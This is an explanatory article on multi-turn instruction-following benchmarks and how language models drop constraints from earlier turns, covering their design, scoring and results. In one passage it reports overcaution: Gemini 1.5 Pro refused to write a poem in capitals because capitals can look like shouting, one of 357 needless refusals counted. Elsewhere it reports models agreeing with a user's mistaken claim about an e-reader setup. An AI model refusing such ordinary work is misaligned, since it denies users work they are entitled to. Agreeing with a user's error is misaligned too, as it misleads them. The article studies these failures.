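# Multi-turn instruction-following benchmarks and how smaller language models lose information from earlier turns

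## What is a multi-turn instruction-following benchmark, and why is a single-turn score not enough?

A multi-turn instruction-following benchmark tests whether a language model's later replies still follow what a user said earlier in the conversation. The user sets a requirement in one message, such as a length or a forbidden word, then moves on to other requests, and the test checks whether later replies still meet the requirement. These tests are fairly new. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field, that much of the early work on measuring and improving language models dealt with isolated prompts, although people seldom express their needs in one self-contained question.

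A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when people use the model. The "9B" in "Qwen3.5 9B" means the model has about nine billion parameters. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. No standard boundary separates small models from large ones, but a workable convention is to call models with under about 10 billion parameters small and those with about 10 to 72 billion mid-sized. Small open-weight models are cheap to run and can stay on a company's own machines, so it matters whether one that scores well on a test also performs well in a long chat.

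Instruction following is the ability to produce a reply that meets the requirements a user has stated. Each requirement is called a constraint. In the request "write about my holiday in under 200 words", the word limit is a constraint and the rest is the task. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) points out that some benchmarks use "instruction" to mean the same thing as "constraint". Constraints that a short program can check, such as a word count, are called verifiable constraints. Others, such as a friendly tone, need a human grader or an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the reply. A benchmark scores every model on the same set of tasks with the same scoring rule. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a single-turn benchmark stops after one turn.

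### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. The software therefore sends five messages at the third turn of a chat: the user's first message, the first reply, the second message, the second reply, and the new message. The model processes all five as one text and writes the sixth.

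Li and colleagues put this in notation. If *q* stands for a user message and *r* for a reply, the history at turn *t* is

*h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, *q*₂, *r*₂, …, *q*ₜ),

and the model, with its parameters fixed, assigns a probability to each possible reply *r*ₜ given *h*ₜ. In plain dialogue nothing else about the conversation enters the calculation. Some systems add search results or notes from a separate memory store, but that is extra material which the surrounding software has to supply at each turn.

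Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, so a developer can send only the newest message. This changes where the conversation is stored more than what the model receives as input. When a developer links a new request to a stored reply, OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input (tokens are the words or word fragments that models process).

Since the history is only text, the earlier replies in it need not be the model's own, as Anthropic tells developers. A benchmark can therefore give every model the same prewritten replies (a fixed history) or let each model continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes (its own history).

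The conversation history must fit in the context window, which is the largest amount of text, reply included, that a model can handle in one request. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes from 200,000 to one million tokens for the company's current models. Benchmark conversations tend to be far shorter. The longest prompt in *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), for example, is about 2,600 words. So when a model loses track of an early request in such a test, the request is still in its input, but the model has failed to use it.

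The exception is a conversation that outgrows the window. Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest messages. Other systems use what Anthropic calls compaction, replacing the early part of the conversation with a summary. Either way, a constraint from the first turn may be lost. A developer who does neither gets an error message once the input alone is too long. Written-out reasoning is a smaller exception. Many models can work through a problem in text before they reply, and for some older Claude models the software deletes that reasoning from the history and keeps only the replies. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, long before it reaches the limit.

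### A three-turn example

Take an invented case. At turn 1 the manager of a block of flats asks a model for an email telling tenants that the water will be off on Thursday morning, in three paragraphs. The model writes three paragraphs. At turn 2 the manager wants the email in capital letters only, and the model sends back the same three paragraphs in capitals. At turn 3 the manager decides to compensate the tenants and asks for the word "voucher" to appear. The model replies:

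> DEAR TENANTS, THE WATER WILL BE OFF ON THURSDAY FROM 9 A.M. UNTIL NOON WHILE A PLUMBER REPLACES A VALVE. PLEASE FILL A JUG BEFOREHAND.
>
> EVERY FLAT WILL RECEIVE A VOUCHER FOR THE CAFÉ DOWNSTAIRS. CALL THE OFFICE WITH ANY QUESTIONS.

| Constraint | Stated at | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs | Turn 1 | Broken (two paragraphs) |
| Capital letters only | Turn 2 | Met |
| Contains "voucher" | Turn 3 | Met, if the check ignores case |

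This email breaks the manager's request for three paragraphs, which the manager never withdrew. Someone skimming it would probably still be content, because it follows the newest instruction. The request is still in the first message of the model's input, followed by two earlier emails that met it. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a three-turn benchmark, counts this as forgetting, because the model met a constraint at one turn and broke it at the next.

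The score depends on whether we count constraints or tasks. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the reply meets, which here is two out of three. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which the reply meets every constraint, so the email counts as a failure.

The example does not show whether the conversation caused the failure. The same model might still have written two paragraphs if the manager had put all three demands in one message. Testing this requires a single-turn control, in which the model gets the same task in one message, and many benchmarks lack one.

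### IFEval, the single-turn ancestor

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called IFEval, which includes all three types of constraint in the email. IFEval tests only requirements that a simple program can check, because human grading was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by another language model was only as good as that model. It covers 25 types of requirement, including a number of paragraphs, a minimum or maximum number of words, a forbidden word, a fixed closing phrase, output in the JSON data format, and no commas.

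For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited the results by hand. Checking replies by program can fail a correct one. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the formatting marks then prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tests altered copies of the reply, such as one without bold marks or without an opening line like "Sure, here it is:", and accepts the reply if any copy passes. This keeps harmless additions from failing a reply, but it also passes some replies that break a rule. For example, removing the first line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

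In 2023 the test was hard enough to be informative. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.57% of individual constraints and met every constraint on 76.89% of prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07% on the same two measures.

Leading models have since come close to the ceiling. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured 95.9% for GPT-5. More to the point here, many small models have arrived there too. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) collects strict prompt-level scores for open-weight models, mostly from their developers' own reports. These are its figures for Google's Gemma models, next to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

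| Model | Parameters | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 90.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B | 94.6 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 98.9 | 85.2 |

Gemma 3 gains 24 points on MMLU-Pro from 4B to 27B, but almost nothing on IFEval. Some small models still score much lower on IFEval, such as Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-H 8B at 71.4, but the better ones already score so high that the test can barely distinguish them from larger models.

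The small remaining differences are not very reliable. In the table, Gemma 3 12B even scores slightly below the 4B model. *OpenCompass* (OpenCompass Team, 2026), a paper on a testing platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that benchmark results are highly sensitive to how the tester writes the prompt. Scores are therefore safest to compare when one party has run all the models in the same way.

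Dong and colleagues measured how much IFEval scores depend on a prompt's wording. They expanded each prompt into ten close variants by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra demand or changing a detail such as the word limit, and gave credit only when a model passed all ten. GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its score, and Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open-weight model, lost 61.8%. Requiring ten passes would lower any model's score, so part of the drop comes from the stricter scoring. The change in rankings is stronger evidence that wording matters. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original test and 7th on the stricter one, even though both are single-turn.

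Models score well below the maximum on multi-turn tests. In *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the strongest of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks that a program can check, and the average was 25.1%. The difference from IFEval scores is not all due to the conversation, because COMPLEXIF takes its constraints from a newer list, and models often miss them even one at a time.

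### What conversation adds

IFEval presents all its constraints together, whereas a user in a conversation adds them one by one. Each stays in force until the user lifts it, so the model has more constraints to follow as the conversation goes on, even when each message is short and easy. Harada and colleagues gave ten models between one and ten compatible constraints in a single message, and the share of replies that met all of them fell steadily as the number of constraints rose. Some of the decline from turn to turn in a multi-turn test must therefore come from the growing number of constraints.

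Users also change their minds. If the manager writes at turn 4 that two paragraphs would be enough, the email that failed earlier becomes correct. A model that still follows every earlier instruction would now get it wrong, and so would one that uses only the latest message. The model must work out which version of each constraint is current, a problem that rarely comes up when all the instructions are in one prompt.

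The request for three paragraphs also moves further back in the conversation with each turn. By turn 3, two complete emails and two later requests separate it from the new reply. By turn 10, there might be thousands of words in between, most of them written by the model.

That last detail adds a difficulty, because the model's mistakes become part of its input. Suppose the second email had already shrunk to two paragraphs. At turn 3 the history would contain the original request for three paragraphs and a more recent email with only two, and a model that just edits the latest version would repeat the error. Kwan and colleagues name distance and carried-over errors like this one as the main factors behind the losses in their test. A single-turn benchmark can't measure either factor, and a multi-turn benchmark with a fixed history mostly excludes carried-over errors, since every model gets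 the same prewritten replies.

There are signs that models sometimes rank differently in conversation than on single-turn tests. If conversation lowered every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would hold and a single-turn test would be enough for choosing between them. In the test by He and colleagues, however, Qwen 2.5 72B was among the leaders at the first turn and had slipped to about seventh of 14 by the third. Kwan and colleagues found that Llama 2 chat models beat Vicuna models on single messages but lost to them in dialogue. Neither case shows whether size matters, because Qwen 2.5 72B is at the very top of the mid-sized range, and the Llama 2 and Vicuna models came in the same two sizes, 7B and 13B. The remaining questions are whether a model's rank on single-turn tests predicts its rank in conversation and, where it does not, whether the smaller open-weight models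 are the ones that fall behind.

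## What do these benchmarks ask a model to do across turns?

The manager's email in the three-turn example tested whether a model kept following an early instruction. Later turns can depend on earlier ones in other ways, and a model that handles one kind of dependence well may handle another poorly. Current benchmarks mostly test six abilities.

### Six abilities

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must keep following an early instruction. A user organising a children's film festival tells the model never to recommend a film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later, the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures. The model must still apply the age rule, although the new request does not repeat it.

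Recalling a fact is a less obvious task because the user gives no instruction to use it. In another conversation, a user looking for a restaurant in Chicago mentions that their girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The user never asks for recipes without nuts, so the model has to notice that the allergy matters.

Applying a revision means replacing an old value with a newer one and updating whatever depends on it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 38-turn conversation about the price of a software subscription. The basic monthly fee drops from 99 to 79, rises to 129 and finally returns to 99, while the annual discount also changes several times. The annual price is twelve times the monthly fee times the discount factor, so a model that uses an outdated fee gets both the monthly and annual prices wrong. With a factor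 of 0.8, for example, a fee of 99 gives 950.40 a year and a fee of 129 gives 1,238.40.

Users also refer back to things without naming them. In a customer-service example from the same benchmark, the user sets a strict procedure for refund requests with evidence. A dozen turns about other tickets follow, the last about a resubmitted document that takes the ordinary route. Then the user asks, "Does it still go that way?" In the benchmark's answer key, "it" means the refund request. Ye and colleagues note that nothing in the question indicates this, and a careful human assistant might ask which ticket the user means. Some failures on such items may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear question.

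Staying consistent with earlier replies matters when a user gets something wrong. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues test this with a conversation in which the model explains how to set up an e-reader, including registering the device after connecting to Wi-Fi. At the end, the user says the device is now connected and asks the model to confirm that the only step left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models they tested agreed without mentioning registration.

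The last ability is withholding an action until a condition is met. In a *Hy-MultiTurn* example set at a pharmaceutical company, the user lists the formal events that would put a batch of medicine into quarantine, such as a hold signed by the head of quality assurance. None of these events happens. There is only a screenshot of a temperature reading, an unsigned draft and some pressure from colleagues. The user then asks for a table of quarantine actions for each batch, which a director wants to forward. A good reply records the known facts and the unmet conditions but leaves out the actions. Some models write that no quarantine is needed yet and then fill in the actions under "notes".

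These abilities can conflict. A model that always defers to the newest message will handle the price changes but fail on the e-reader, while one that sticks to its earlier replies will do the opposite.

### From MT-Bench to StructFlowBench

MT-Bench, an early and widely used benchmark, did not separate these abilities. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role play and maths. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the user gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for a value of x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a model can find the second answer by looking back at its first.

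GPT-4 judges each reply, giving it up to ten points, and a model's score is the average over all 160 replies. Half of those replies answer an opening message, so the score partly measures single-turn ability. It did show a difference that knowledge tests missed. LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, scored 47.0 on the multiple-choice test MMLU but only 2.61 on MT-Bench, while a 7B model trained on about 3,000 conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU and 5.95 on MT-Bench. The smaller model did better on MT-Bench because of its chat training, and the lack of such training would have hurt LLaMA's first replies too.

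MT-Bench soon had little room left at the top. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 in 2023, and leading models now exceed 9.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides conversation into 13 tasks, with 1,388 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote and human annotators selected. The tasks include recalling early details, working out what a pronoun refers to, rephrasing the previous answer, and keeping a correct answer when the user disputes it. In a task called "separate input", the first message gives an instruction and later messages supply the material. In one example, the user wrote "Provide a synonym of the following word" without giving a word. The model should have waited for the word, but it made up "happy" and answered "joyful".

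Bai and colleagues tested 21 models and averaged their scores at each turn. The averages fell after the first turn on recall, pronouns and both rephrasing tasks (one for content, one for format). On two tasks with distractions, they also fell at the second turn, when the distraction begins. Bai and colleagues attribute part of this to forgetting, but some of the drop must come from the task getting harder, because the first message of a recall dialogue has nothing earlier to recall.

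On other tasks, including separate input and asking the user for clarification, scores rose from turn to turn. The benchmark gives every model the same prewritten history, which contains good replies whose pattern the model can copy. When Bai and colleagues tested this effect on these two tasks with a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, its scores rose across turns with the prewritten replies and fell when it continued from its own. A model can therefore seem to get better or worse during a conversation depending on whose replies are in the history.

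A different approach is to classify how each turn relates to earlier ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, distinguish six relations:

| Relation | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Follow-up | Builds on the previous turn |
| Refinement | Changes or clarifies the previous request |
| Recall | Goes back two or more turns |
| Expansion | Explores subtopics of an earlier theme |
| Summary | Asks for several turns to be drawn together |
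| Unrelatedness | Starts a new topic |

The paper tests 13 models on 155 dialogues, each about four turns long and built around these relations. For every relation except unrelatedness, an LLM judge decided whether the reply fitted the relation. Refinement was the hardest relation. No model scored above 0.80 on it, while all scored at least 0.91 on follow-ups.

Li and colleagues suspect that models mistake a refinement for an ordinary follow-up. A user who refines a request changes some constraints and expects the rest to stand. In their example, the user asks for a 200-word summary of a climate report, and Qwen2.5 14B writes 197 words. The user then asks for more specific recommendations and a cost-benefit analysis, and the model writes 217 words, 17 more than the user originally requested.

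The best models also came close to the maximum here. DeepSeek-V3 met 97% of the constraints and met every constraint in 93% of the instructions.

### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed *MultiChallenge* to be a test that leading models would fail. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,200 words. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes only the reply to that message, so the earlier turns are fixed.

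The conversations fall into four categories. The film festival case is an example of instruction retention (69 conversations), in which the first message sets a rule for the whole conversation and nothing later contradicts it. The nut allergy case is an example of inference memory (113 conversations), in which the final message never asks directly for the fact the model has to remember, because a question like "does my girlfriend have nut allergies" would be too easy. The e-reader case is an example of self-coherence (50 conversations).

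In reliable version editing (41), the model has to find the right version of a text from far back in the conversation, copy it without errors and edit it. For example, the user and the model work through several versions of a schedule, and then the user asks to return to "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time", with a further change.

"Self-coherence" is a slightly misleading name, because the test mostly measures whether a model stays consistent with replies it didn't write. When Scale generated the conversations, a model drawn at random from a pool of six wrote the replies in each one, and human editors then revised the result.

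For each conversation, a human annotator wrote a rubric with a single yes/no question, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. An LLM judge can answer it from the final reply alone, without following the conversation, which brought its verdicts much closer to those of human raters. These are the human raters' own results, as the percentage of conversations that each model passed:

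| Model | Instruction retention | Inference memory | Version editing | Self-coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 37.3 | 24.4 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| o1-preview | 34.3 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4 | 15.3 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.9 | 17.0 | 4.9 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| Mistral Large | 21.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 20.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 12.5 |

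The best average score at launch in early 2025 was 41.4%. The scores are low partly because Scale kept a conversation only if at least three of these same six models failed it, so the six together could hardly have averaged more than 50%. The scores measure how the models compare on hard cases, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

The ranking of the models varies by column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on instruction retention and self-coherence, and o1-preview leads on the other two. The version editing column covers only 41 conversations, so Llama's 4.9% means it passed two.

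*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) announced a revision of the benchmark in March 2026. Scale changed 54 tasks, about a fifth of the total, whose wording or rubric was open to dispute, and switched to a newer judge. Gemini 3 Pro now led with 65.67, ahead of two versions of GPT-5 at about 63. The open-weight models trailed by 15 to 20 points.

Version editing was the hardest category by a wide margin. Models averaged about 38.5 on it, and the best scored 57.50, compared with a best score of 81.96 on inference memory. At launch, the six models' averages on the two categories were close, at about 19 on version editing and 21 on inference memory. Models have since become much better at using a fact the user mentioned, but have improved less at going back to an earlier draft.

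Models have since passed the score of 66 that Gupta and Siegel speculated might be a soft ceiling for current methods. By April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had scored 75.52 on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard. In late October, the leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first with 81.95, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70 and Muse Spark, still at 75.52. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The conversations have also been public since early 2025, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the best models of 2026 now pass most of a test that Scale built from the failures of 2024's best models.

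### Hy-MultiTurn

The conversations in *Hy-MultiTurn*, from July 2026, are much longer, with 12 to 76 turns. Ye and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, identified six recurring causes of failure in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. They then wrote new Chinese dialogues for each cause, for a total of 209 tasks. Much of the text between the important messages is small talk and unrelated requests.

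The six types account for a large share of the errors models make in practice. In a separate sample of 1,875 conversations, which Tencent had already filtered for likely problems, 1,354 contained a serious error, and 47.5% of those errors fitted one of the six types. Most of the others were errors such as invented facts and failed tool calls, which can just as easily happen in the first turn.

This table gives the best and worst scores among the 22 configurations that Ye and colleagues tested:

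| Failure type | What the model has to do | Turns | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Use a fact mentioned in passing | 26–60 | 71.2 | 19.2 |
| Precise execution | Meet dozens of accumulated rules | 21–62 | 87.4 | 58.4 |
| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest value of everything | 25–76 | 90.0 | 19.6 |
| Object localisation | Pick out items by several conditions | 22–55 | 95.2 | 44.4 |
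| Action suppression | Hold back until a condition is met | 12–15 | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| Reference resolution | Work out what "it" refers to | 18–21 | 78.0 | 20.8 |

In the example for constraint memory, the user complains at turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch, and never mentions the cat again. Some forty turns follow about skincare, television dramas and a yoga class. At turn 45 the user asks for ten pretty, long-blooming flowers for the living room and bedroom, and suggests lilies and roses. To pass, the model has to leave out lilies, which are lethal to cats, and every other flower that is toxic to them, including tulips and hyacinths. It earns further credit for warning the user and for suggesting safe alternatives.

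A model can fail these tasks even when it retains information from earlier turns. In one pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and treated lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. Measuring how much of a low score comes from forgetting would require a single-turn control.

In one example of precise execution, a user spends 21 turns on a government notice about food safety, interrupted by questions about civil servants and quantum computing. The notice can use the common Chinese character 的 at most seven times, its first and last paragraphs must have the same number of sentences, and the word for "responsibility" must appear exactly three times, in three different paragraphs. These requirements would be hard to meet even if they came in a single message.

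Each task has a rubric of between 3 and 176 criteria, and each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ according to its importance. The main score is the weighted credit,

credit = (sum of *w*ᵢ over the criteria met) / (sum of all *w*ᵢ).

The second score is a task-level pass rate. In three of the categories (constraint memory, action suppression and reference resolution), one criterion also acts as a gate, so a reply that fails it gets zero on both scores. For example, a reply that suggests nine safe flowers and one lily gets zero.

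The 22 configurations come from 17 models, five of which ran both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning. All five did better overall with it. GPT-5.5 came first on both scores, earning 77.2% of the weighted credit but meeting every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. Tencent's own Hy3 had the widest gap between the two scores, at 67.2% and 24.4%. A large gap is unsurprising because many tasks have dozens of criteria. Meeting every requirement matters more to someone who forwards the reply unread than to someone who edits it first.

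Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly because they were difficult and separated the models well, so these scores also come from hard cases. The paper covers only what it calls frontier configurations, so it is at most indirect evidence about small open-weight models.

### Why the ranking depends on the abilities tested

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are practically tied on *Hy-MultiTurn*, with 71.7% and 71.6% of the weighted credit. But Claude leads by 83.4 to 53.8 on constraint synthesis, where values keep changing, and Gemini leads by 76.6 to 49.9 on reference resolution, which involves distant references. A benchmark that tested only one of these tasks would therefore separate the two models by more than 25 points.

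To see how general this is, Ye and colleagues ranked the configurations separately in each category and compared the rankings in pairs. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a configuration's two ranks and *n* is the number of configurations. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and exactly opposite ones give −1. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. With 22 configurations, a correlation of 0.90 means that a configuration typically moves by about three places from one ranking to the other. At 0.47 it moves by six or seven.

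Chance explains some of these changes in rank. Each category has only 34 or 35 tasks, and on action suppression all the scores lie within 15 points of each other, so small chance differences in score can reorder the models. Chance is a weaker explanation for constraint synthesis, where scores range from 19.6 to 90.0 but the ranking still correlates only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings in four other categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second on constraint memory and reference resolution but 19th on constraint synthesis.

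However, all the correlations are positive, so the abilities have something in common. Using the best model for each category would raise the overall score only from 77.2% to 81.1%. "Multi-turn ability" is best understood as several related abilities. A strong model tends to be good at most of them, but two models of similar overall strength can have very different weaknesses.

Older results that include small models are consistent with this. On MT-Bench-101, Yi 34B ranked second overall, behind GPT-4, but scored lower than the much smaller Qwen 7B on the separate input task (6.79 versus 7.75). On StructFlowBench, Mistral 7B had the lowest overall scores of the 13 models and the lowest refinement score (0.59), yet only DeepSeek-V3 beat it on recall. Mistral's high recall rank could be luck, because the recall scores differ by multiples of about 0.03, which suggests that there were only about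 thirty recall items.

The benchmarks also cover different abilities. This is a rough match between their categories:

| Ability | MT-Bench-101 | MultiChallenge | Hy-MultiTurn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an early instruction | Separate input | Instruction retention | Precise execution |
| Recall a fact | Context memory | Inference memory | Constraint memory |
| Apply a revision | Rephrasing | Version editing | Constraint synthesis |
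| Resolve a distant reference | Pronouns | Version editing | Reference resolution |
| Stay consistent with earlier replies | Self-affirmation | Self-coherence | None |
| Withhold an action | Clarification (in part) | None | Action suppression |

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues in which the model uses software tools for the user. Each dialogue opens with a deliberately incomplete request, so that the model has to ask for the missing details, and continues with two more requests that depend on the context. Ranking the models by dialogue quality could give a very different order from ranking them by task success, even on the same dialogues.

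Every model in that test also did worse on the later requests than on the first. The best one handled 69.6% of single requests and 39.8% of whole dialogues. Most of that drop comes from having to succeed three times, since three independent successes at 69.6% each would happen only about 34% of the time.

All this complicates the comparison with single-turn tests. A small model that does well on IFEval and badly on MultiChallenge may have lost track of the conversation, but it could also have dropped in the ranking without forgetting any instructions. A quarter of its MultiChallenge score comes from version editing and another quarter from standing by earlier advice, and IFEval tests neither of these.

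## How are the conversations built and scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A model's score also depends on who wrote the earlier replies in the conversation and how strictly the benchmark scores the last one. Multi-IF (He et al.) builds directly on IFEval and checks every constraint by program, so no judge's opinion affects the score.

### How an IFEval prompt becomes a conversation

Each English conversation in Multi-IF opens with an unchanged IFEval prompt. For each of the next two turns, He and colleagues picked a type of constraint at random from IFEval's list and had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, word it as a user might. For example, "all uppercase" became a request to answer in English and entirely in capital letters. They gave Llama the user's earlier messages but no replies, so the user never reacts to the tested model's answers.

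Randomly drawn constraints can contradict each other, for instance when the first message asks for a short summary and the second for at least 800 words. Llama flagged such conflicts, and people then checked the conversations and removed those whose constraints could not all be met. Llama also translated the conversations into French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese, and human annotators rewrote about 15% of the translations. Each language's set leaves out constraints that make no sense in that language, such as capital letters in Chinese. A final pass removed politically or religiously sensitive prompts, leaving 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages.

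The model under test answers the first message, then receives its own answer together with the second message, and so on. At each turn a program checks the new reply against every constraint so far. The reported score is the average of four percentages: the constraint-level and the task-level pass rate, each under IFEval's strict and loose rules. These are some of the results, averaged over the eight languages:

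| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.877 | 0.783 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 | 0.615 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.725 | 0.570 | 0.496 |
| Average of all 14 models | 0.801 | 0.694 | 0.608 |

All 14 models' scores fell at every step, but some of the decline comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose a model meets any constraint 90% of the time, whatever came before. With one constraint in force, it scores 0.90 on both pass rates. With three, its constraint-level rate is still 0.90, but it meets all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), so the average of the two rates drops to about 0.81. This model loses about nine points without forgetting anything, compared with an average loss of 19 points for the real models.

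The averages also hide large differences between languages. From the first turn to the third, o1-preview's score fell 8 points in English (0.856 to 0.773) and 30 in Russian (0.835 to 0.531). He et al. suspect that models saw too little Russian in training, but that does not easily explain why o1-preview did almost as well in Russian as in English at the first turn. A problem in how the benchmark translates or checks the constraints added later could produce the same pattern.

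### Forgetting and correcting

A falling score does not show whether a model breaks constraints it had already met or only fails the new ones. He and colleagues therefore compare each reply with the one before it, using two ratios:

forgetting ratio = (constraints met at the previous turn but broken now) / (all constraints met at the previous turn)

correction ratio = (constraints broken at the previous turn but met now) / (all constraints broken at the previous turn)

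In the manager's email example, the model met two constraints at turn 2 and broke one of them at turn 3, so its forgetting ratio is 50%.

The paper shows the forgetting ratios in a bar chart, without exact figures. The ratio was generally low for o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two larger Llama 3.1 models, and highest for the two Gemini 1.5 models. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it fell as size rose from 8B to 405B. To the researchers' surprise, models generally forgot more between the first and second turns than between the second and third. o1-preview and o1-mini had the highest correction ratios, at about 25%, while the other models were lower and close together. The researchers attribute this lead to the hidden reasoning the two o1 models do before replying.

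"Forgetting" is a loose name for what the first ratio measures. The imaginary model that meets any constraint 90% of the time would have a forgetting ratio of 10% purely by chance. But it would also correct 90% of its errors at the next turn, while the best real models corrected only about a quarter. So errors in Multi-IF tend to persist, either because some constraints are too hard for a model at any turn or because the model copies its earlier mistake. The ratios alone don't show which.

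The two ratios together determine how well a model keeps its old constraints. If it met a share *a* of them at one turn, and its forgetting and correction ratios are *F* and *C*, then at the next turn it meets

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*C*.

With *a* = 85%, *F* = 10% and *C* = 25%, the share falls to about 80%. If the ratios stayed constant, it would level off at *C*/(*C* + *F*), or 71%. Either halving the forgetting or doubling the correction would raise that level to 83%, so correcting mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them in a long conversation.

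Using programs makes the checks repeatable, but a useless reply can still pass. When a user asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to put a poem in capital letters, it refused because capitals can look like shouting, and wrote the refusal in capitals. A program checking for capitals would pass that reply. He et al. used o1-preview to look for needless refusals and found 357 among 4,501 Gemini responses. Removing them raised Gemini's third-turn score only from 0.540 to 0.550, so needless refusals explain little of its poor result.

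### EvolIF and the user who gives up

Multi-IF conversations stop after three turns, however well the model is doing. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which the length of the conversation depends on the model.

A program plans what the simulated user wants in three layers: the topic, the topic's instruction, which is its current set of constraints, and the details of each constraint, such as the number of bullet points. At every turn, the program continues the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and then adds, removes or changes constraints. The constraints fall into 12 groups, such as length, format and letter case. A topic can have only one constraint from each group at a time, so it can't require both all capitals and all lower case. A language model then writes the message in one of 500 personal styles.

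In one example, the user asks for a happy song to support a proposal for a new school playground, and then asks the model to begin with the word "kids". Later the user moves on to a description of an Indian restaurant. When the user comes back to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points, the reply must still be happy and begin with "kids", although the new message mentions neither requirement.

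The simulated user has a patience score *P*, which starts at 3:

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ − 1 if the reply at turn *t* fails, and *P*ₜ = 3 if it succeeds.

The conversation ends when *P* reaches 0, which takes three failures in a row. Jia and colleagues ran ten models on 150 such conversations. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Turns before the user quits | Fully correct turns | Longest correct streak | Stability (%) |
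|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.32 | 14.09 | 8.80 | 66.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.36 | 11.41 | 7.17 | 60.81 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.75 | 7.17 | 4.77 | 54.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.02 | 5.80 | 3.97 | 47.47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.86 | 3.91 | 2.83 | 38.56 |

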